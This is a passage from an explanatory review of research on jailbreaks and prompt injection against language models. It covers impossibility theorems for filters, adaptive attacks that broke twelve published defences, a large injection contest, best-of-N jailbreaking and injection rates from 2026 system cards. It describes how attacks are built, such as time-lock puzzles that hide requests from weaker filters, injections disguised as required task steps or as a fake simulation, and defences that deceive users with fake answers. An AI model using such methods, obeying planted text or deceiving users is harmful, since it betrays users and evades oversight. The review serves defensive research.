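With 10% carry-over, J* never exceeds 0.80, however many disguises the attacker invents. This limit depends on each unit of effort protecting against a fixed share of all disguises. If each unit instead protected fully against only nine other disguises, the defender would in effect have ten times the budget, and the attacker could still overwhelm it by combining more skills. The matrix also covers only disguises for the same intent, so even in the general model, learning to refuse one kind of harmful request does not help with any other kind.

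Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that protection against one disguise carries over to others. They attacked GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, with a filter on its requests and answers, and counted an attempt as successful if the answer passed the filter and was of some use for the attacker's intent. The success rate per attempt was 20% when the attacker could choose between two disguises, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining two disguises raised it to 50%. More disguises helped, as the theory predicts, but by much less than the formula implies. If protection shrank in proportion to the number of disguises, the share of failed attempts would have fallen from 80% with two disguises to 16% with ten, but it was still 55%. The comparison is rough, because the defence in the experiments stayed the same, while the defender in the theory readjusts.

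Heavy disguise also makes things harder for the attacker, who has to extract something useful from an answer written as, say, a metaphor inside a poem. In a more realistic version of the game, Wu and colleagues assume that answers become less useful as the number of skills k grows and eventually become useless. The attacker then does best with a limited number of skills. If that number is small, the defender has only a small set of combinations to worry about.

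### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues propose that the defender mislead the attacker about where the defence is weak. The system might appear to accept a malicious request but return a harmless, useless answer. The attacker takes this for a success and keeps disguising requests the same way, so the defender can concentrate on blocking that disguise.

The formula then no longer depends on the number of combinations. With a whole-number budget c, the defender can fully block the c most likely intents, and J* is 1 minus their combined probability. In the example, a budget of 5 would reduce J* to 0.50 and a budget of 10 would reduce it to zero, for any k.

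This works only on an attacker who believes the false information. Someone who knows that the system sometimes gives fake answers can check them, for instance by asking a question whose answer they already know. Wu and colleagues did not test whether real attackers would be fooled. Instead, they forced the attacker to use the disguises that the system resisted best, which reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% to 71%, depending on the model. Against GPT-4, the attacker still succeeded in about 31% of attempts, down from 52%.

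Wu and colleagues also did not measure the harm to honest users, which could be large. A user who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible but useless answer may act on it. Wu and colleagues note that such answers could look like the errors that language models make anyway. For example, an email assistant might tell the user that it has sent a reply when it has not. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the system catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would give fake answers to 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users.

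### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers go further than Wu and colleagues and argue that no defence of a certain kind can stop every attack, whatever its budget.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Under Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a system's guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The first version of the argument assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on prompt length. Infinitely many prompts then violate the policy, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. By the theorem, every such checker has a true statement that it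 can never verify. Vassilev gives a second version of the argument for models with a limited input length.

The conclusion does not follow from the proof. The unverifiable statement is that no program shorter than a certain length can output a particular forbidden prompt. This describes how far the prompt can be compressed, which a filter does not need to know to block it. The proof even relies on a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts, so it assumes that a program can recognise them. Vassilev adds that the theorem gives attackers no recipe, and recommends updating the rules as new attacks appear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, accept Vassilev's conclusion but read it as a limit on static defences only, since each update can change which attacks remain uncovered.

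*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) has a firmer starting point in Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. A filter that has to judge every program a model might write will therefore make mistakes. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers.

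Their other result does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user specifies, that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. For any harmless sentence and any forbidden text, some code turns the text into the sentence. A filter that checks only the output must therefore block everything or nothing.

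This proof allows codes that no attacker could use. Someone would already have to know a set of instructions to design a code that turns them into "Good morning". An ordinary cipher can hide an unknown answer, but it usually produces obvious gibberish, which a strict filter could block. A filter that also checks the user's request may detect the instruction to encode. Glukhov and colleagues also describe a more practical problem, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. No single answer breaks the rules, but the user needs to know how the pieces fit.

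*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would ever do something harmful. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because it could be a finite list of forbidden texts, though it may be impossible to build. Even where no perfect filter exists, a filter's average error on ordinary use can be made arbitrarily small.

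Amer and colleagues also show that software can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it can see and stop every action before it happens. A rule against sending email to unknown addresses is one such ban. Software can enforce it without judging what a message means, so the theorems about meaning do not apply.

### Short attacks and weak filters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closer to describing what an attack would cost. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which has a small weight α. Each sentence typical of the bad component makes it more likely that the bad component is "speaking", much as a few lines of dialogue reveal which character is on stage. The number β measures how strongly an average sentence shifts the balance. The theorem says that a prompt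 of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's.

The researchers estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. With values of 20 and 10, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. The weight α is then about two in a billion, and making it another million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. In an experiment, the chat version of Llama 2 began to behave badly after about three sentences written by a copy that the researchers had trained to be disagreeable. The estimated β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the model before safety training, so the training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out once a prompt points to it.

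Some of the theorem's assumptions are strong. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and nobody can take a real model apart to check whether it contains such a component. The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and it does not cover a separate filter, which might notice three hostile sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard. They also find that a longer system prompt, or refusals earlier in the conversation, forces the attacker to write more. They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness, which may be easier to bring out than detailed help with a crime.

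Filters are often smaller and use less computation than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. The attack uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, makes the key the solution to a puzzle, and hides both in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter does not. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers believe, there are models for which no filter of this kind can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

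The theorem shows that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs for the purpose. Their model automatically searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, a design they admit is contrived. An ordinary model would need instructions to search for the puzzle, and a filter could read those instructions. The theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the company would then have to run two large models and trust the second one. Their related theorem about output filters covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but there they define harm so that recognising it requires solving the puzzle. Both theorems concern filters that cannot see inside the model, so they leave open what a defender could do by monitoring its internal activity.

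### From existence to cost

A proof that an attack exists does not show that an attacker has the resources to find it. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the practical risk. If a share α of all uses is hostile, a hostile use succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of damage, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. (This α is unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' α.) For example, if one use in 10,000 is hostile, 5% of those succeed, and each success does at least $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use.

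An impossibility theorem of this kind shows at most that σ is above zero for an attacker who already has the right input. It holds whether finding that input takes ten attempts or ten trillion. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt, ten attempts would cost a tenth of a cent and ten trillion a billion dollars.

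## How published defences fared against adaptive attackers

Researchers have attacked published defences to learn how hard it is to find attacks that work. The defences often do far worse in these tests than in the papers that introduced them. In the central study, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

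### Four kinds of attacker

Every attacker in the study repeatedly proposes attacks, scores how the system responds and uses the most promising attacks to write the next batch. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's weights to compute which wording changes would help. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights are updated during the attack so that it produces more of whatever scored well. A search attacker keeps a pool of past attacks. One language model rewrites the best of them and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

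For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they expected to do best. Most of the injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment in which simulated agents handle email, team chat and travel bookings. AgentDojo also comes with a fixed attack, a single template that researchers reuse everywhere. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The search attacker's success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of its queries worked.

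### Why each family of defence failed

Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the search attacker succeeded against both defences in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four models tested. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step needed to complete the user's task, so emphasising that task, as both defences do, did not stop them. The third defence, RPO, uses an automatically optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attacker beat it 98% of the time.

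Three other defences train the model itself on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The search attacker reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against StruQ, a similar defence, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. The models had learned to resist the attacks in their training data but not new ones, such as text that imitated a system prompt.

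Four more of the defences are filters. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, while Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. When they protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attacker succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and in 90% to 94% against the others. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes about a routine procedure. A filter that receives only the note cannot detect that the user never asked for the procedure, and blocking all such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

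The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that changed the protected model's task but still let the detector repeat the word. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary in the second run. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as coming from planted text. The search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 without information about how MELON worked. With full information, it succeeded in 95% by writing instructions that applied only in the first run.

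As a group, people did even better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both faced, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### What a low score on a fixed test means

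The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results for two models, with and without a defence. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
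| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in every scenario even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score in this test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence. The 1% figure for Spotlighting has a similar explanation, since it comes from a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, and the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

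The fairest measure of a defence is how much it lowers an adaptive attacker's success rate compared with no defence. By this measure, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard lowered the search attacker's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and the agent completed no fewer ordinary tasks. However, the search's results vary considerably from run to run, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

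Fixed tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a scheme with six classes of injection technique and reports that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them. A defence could fail against all the other classes without lowering its benchmark score. The paper also quotes a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, in which the model's developer warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

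An adaptive test can miss weaknesses as well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker had put too little effort into the technique that worked best. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method against injections, reports that an automated attacker failed so completely against most of the defended models that it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have found a first success and built on it. All these attack success rates are therefore minimum estimates of what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

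Fixed tests remain useful for some purposes because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and a defence that fails one is certainly weak. Adaptive tests are harder to compare because researchers often withhold their attack programs to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker for prompt injection that they could reproduce from public code, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

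### Knowledge, memory and feedback

Some experiments have measured separately what an adaptive attacker gains from knowing the defence and from learning between attempts.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. It tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave the attacker the weights of both the model and the defence. The attacker succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases against every defence. Its basic method adds a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model more likely to call the tool the attacker wants. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which catches most gibberish. On Vicuna, strings designed without regard to this filter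 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 76% for strings designed to read more naturally. Another defence rewords incoming text, which scrambles the strings. On Llama 3, designing the strings to survive the rewording raised their success rate from 8% to 54%.

Knowing how the defence worked helped less against MELON, raising the attack success rate by 19 percentage points. The search attacker had probably already found much of what it needed by trial and error.

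In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios to study what attackers learn from earlier attempts. In one scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the reply to its reviewers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

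Repetition alone could have caused this rise, so Jain and colleagues ran a further test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their past attempts and the defender's answers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of earlier ones succeeded in none. The gain in these scenarios therefore came from learning. The test was small, and a weaker defence might fail against repetition alone.

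Critics often object that the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests got too much feedback. The search attacker could read the agent's output and, when it faced a filter, could also see the filter's confidence that the text was an attack. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant sees neither. Ma and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker, which did not know what defence was in place and learned only how often each injection had worked. A thief who plants instructions to redirect payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive. Their attacker had six rounds to improve each injection.

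Even with so little information, the attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The rate reached only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was more resistant. Both figures are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The poorer feedback may explain some of the difference, but the attacker also had far fewer attempts and faced different models. Success also depended heavily on the user's request. Attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 54% of the time when the user told the agent to carry out whatever a document said, compared with 17% when the user had specified the whole task. A planted instruction no longer has to look like a command if the user leaves the choice of action to the document.

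### Models released in 2026

Most of the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist old attacks much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

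| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search over many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed disguises, because Franco counts a whole search as one attempt even though it can send many prompts, but the gap is too large for this to explain. Franco tried six disguises on each request, and they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. Even if every success had come from a different request, the disguises would have worked for only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5.

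However, an attack can work on a new model without being adaptive. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as a full search, and the model resisted the rewording much less well than its predecessor did. A newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the change. Fable 5 did well against the search, but it gave no answer at all to 44% of the prompts in the two lower rows of the table, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, the search succeeded about 10% of the time against each.

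The newest prompt injection results come from Kurakin and colleagues, who built a swarm of 16 AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. The swarm attacked Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google released in autumn 2026, in 100 scenarios. It failed in all of them when it ran on any of three older Gemini models. When it ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320 allowed. The stronger attacker focused sooner on promising approaches and was better at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

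The attacker's ability thus matters as much as whether it adapts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that one well-known automated method succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. A low success rate may also stop being accurate as attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 76% of scenarios when the swarm ran on the weakest attacking model, but in only 34% when it ran on the strongest. A company that leaves a defence unchanged for a year may therefore be less protected by the end, even if nobody has discovered a specific flaw in it.

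### What the tests leave out

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of an attack because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure. This is a sensible standard for cryptography, but the builder of an email assistant may be satisfied if stealing a profit forecast costs more than the forecast is worth. Few of the 12 defences would meet even that standard if attackers can practise freely. A successful search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The defences would look better if the provider could detect failed attempts and block the sender, which none of these tests allowed.

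The tests also provide little evidence about complete commercial products. Most of the 12 defences come from research papers or open-source projects, and Nasr and colleagues evaluated each on its own. Franco did not include the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed model, and Kurakin and colleagues switched Google's off in their main tests. They left these safeguards on in one smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash, where a version of the swarm that ran on an open model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. In the main tests, without outside safeguards, the same model withstood the strongest attacker in only 1 of 100 scenarios. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the safeguards contributed.

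A more important gap is that Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which restrict an agent's actions by planning them before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions cannot change such a plan, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. These systems suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL and three other systems that limit an agent's actions, and found that they mostly held up against adaptive attacks. One of them, DRIFT, partly relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled attackers' success rate against it, though only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but usually reduced the agent's usefulness the most.

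These systems are also static defences, since their rules do not change in response to an attack, so being static is not enough to make a defence fail. The defences that failed badly all depend on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, and an attacker can keep rewording text until the model makes a mistake. The evidence for restricting actions is weaker, however. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of it still comes from fixed benchmarks, the same kind of test that once made the broken defences look strong.

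Even a fixed instruction to the model can stop some adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, this lowered the attackers' success rate from 41% to 26%. Forged reviewer scores, which had fooled the defender in 13 of 45 contests about accepting a paper, no longer worked at all. The paragraph made no difference in a scenario where the defender had to keep a password secret.

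Jain and colleagues also tested a defender that remembered earlier rounds of the attack, and the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Instructions written for a continuing conversation did not help the attacker, whose success rate fell to 15%. But an attacker who can open a new session faces a defender with no memory of the last one, unless the provider tracks attacks across sessions.

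## From one attempt to many: how success accumulates and what it costs

An attacker who can open as many sessions as they like can respond to a low success rate by trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a success rate p of 0.5%, the attacker needs 139 attempts to have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with eight attempts if p is 8.5%. These were the lowest and highest rates among 13 models in a contest described below. For small p, the attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts to reach even odds, so a developer who cuts the success rate to a tenth makes the attacker need about ten times as many attempts. By this formula, no rate above zero is safe against someone with unlimited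 free attempts.

### Easy and hard scenarios

In real attempts, success accumulates more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Under the formula, the rate would reach 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be nearly 100% long before the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, the attack failed every time.

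The two later percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes a test of this kind with 14 scenarios. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14 scenarios, the attacker failed 200 times in a row in three of them but succeeded easily in others.

The formula gives wrong results because it uses the same value of p for every scenario. The table shows three sets of 100 scenarios, each set with an average success rate of 5% per attempt.

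| Success rate per attempt | Broken after 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in all 100 scenarios | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 81% in 5 scenarios, 1% in the other 95 | 5% | 14% | 65% |
| 50% in 10 scenarios, zero in the other 90 | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who makes one attempt per scenario cannot tell these sets apart. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, the true curve lies below the one the formula predicts, because attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and later attempts go to the hard ones. The curve levels off at the share of scenarios in which the attack can work.

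Sometimes the share of scenarios broken keeps rising with more attempts and shows no visible ceiling. Suppose a set contains many scenarios in which an attack is very unlikely to succeed but still can, so that the share with a success rate below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero. The share still unbroken after k attempts then falls roughly as a power law, k^(−b). With b = 0.5, an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut the unbroken share to a tenth of its previous value.

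Hughes, Price and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their attack sent each harmful request repeatedly, with random changes to its surface form, such as capitalisation, until the model gave a harmful answer. With 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, this logarithm nearly equals the share of requests that still fail. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful because it lets a tester estimate the result of ten thousand attempts from a few hundred, as long as the success rate does not level off in between.

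An attacker that learns can instead succeed more often as attempts accumulate. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm broke 13 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, it would have broken about 26 by the 320th attempt, but it broke 34, even though it had already broken the easiest ones. An estimate based on the first hundred attempts can therefore be too low for an attacker that learns, although it can be too high for one that only repeats.

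### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and help from AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a graphical interface.

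In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The contestant controls the text of a marketing message in the mailbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. Most scenarios also required that the assistant's final answer not reveal what it had done. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

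Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. These figures may be slightly low, because contestants chose to submit only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so contestants did not run out of working attacks, even after 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. They may not have kept breaking new scenarios, however, because the contest counted successful attacks and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A contestant with a working email could reword it and succeed again. The Opus 4.6 test, in which success levelled off, used a different count, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

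The contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that the main results cover and Opus 4.5 in 13. The formula would have predicted about 30 for Opus 4.5 if they had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios. This comparison is rough because they could choose their scenarios freely, but the gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of technique. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the most successful, which plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked only 4.3% of the time. Ye and colleagues measured this kind of role confusion inside models. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. General ability did not explain this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, scored about the same on a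 hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

### Reusing an attack

If an attack also works elsewhere, later successes take fewer attempts than the first. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on its smaller relative, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

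Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weak models. But the sample of 44 is small, and contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for others, which would inflate the figures. Chance also plays a part, since many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

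At these rates, a success took about 200 attempts on average against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker targeting only Gemini's users is better off developing the attack on Gemini. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses may do better to develop it on Opus 4.5, despite the extra attempts, because an attack that works there has a fair chance of working on the company's model too.

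Some attacks also worked across tasks. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks by one contestant succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. They told the agent that it was in a simulation and presented the planted instructions as the simulation's controls. The contestant needed only small changes to adapt this pattern to a new scenario. For several models, successes began to accumulate faster at some point in the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues link the sharpest rises to the discovery of patterns like this.

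Contestants also had more information than an outside attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the planted text, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. This limit is reasonable for similarly skilled attackers who know less, but a stronger attacker with the same information could exceed it.

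### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

Anthropic reports attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the coding version of Shade against earlier Claude models on the test's own scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the new models. The browser test instead reuses attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives results with the models' reasoning switched on and without safeguards designed for prompt injection.

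| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 |

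The formula fails here too. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 attempts should have broken Opus 5 in nearly every coding scenario, but the earlier attacker broke it in 27 of 40. Counting failures by attempt and by scenario can also rank models differently. In the graphical interface, Opus 5's five failures were all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1's two were in different scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks worse by attempts but better by scenarios, although the numbers are too small to establish a difference between the two models.

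The stronger coding attacker was trained longer and on more varied attacks than the earlier one, but it faced the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. It succeeded against Opus 5 in all 13 scenarios where the earlier attacker had failed 200 times. The level at which a curve flattens therefore depends partly on the attacker.

The number of attempts also affects how useful a safeguard appears. Before the model acts on what a tool returns, Anthropic's probes check it for text that looks like a planted instruction and flag any they find. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Each success took five or six attempts on average instead of one. The probes therefore protect an assistant well if something else, such as a limit on repeated emails from one sender, keeps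 the number of attempts low, but they achieved very little in this test against an attacker with 200 attempts.

Fable 5.1's coding figures mostly reflect the performance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request in which Fable 5.1's filters detect content related to hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filters diverted about 64% of requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall success rate of 56.87% implies that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the diverted requests. Filters meant to prevent misuse by users had given outside attackers a more vulnerable target. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

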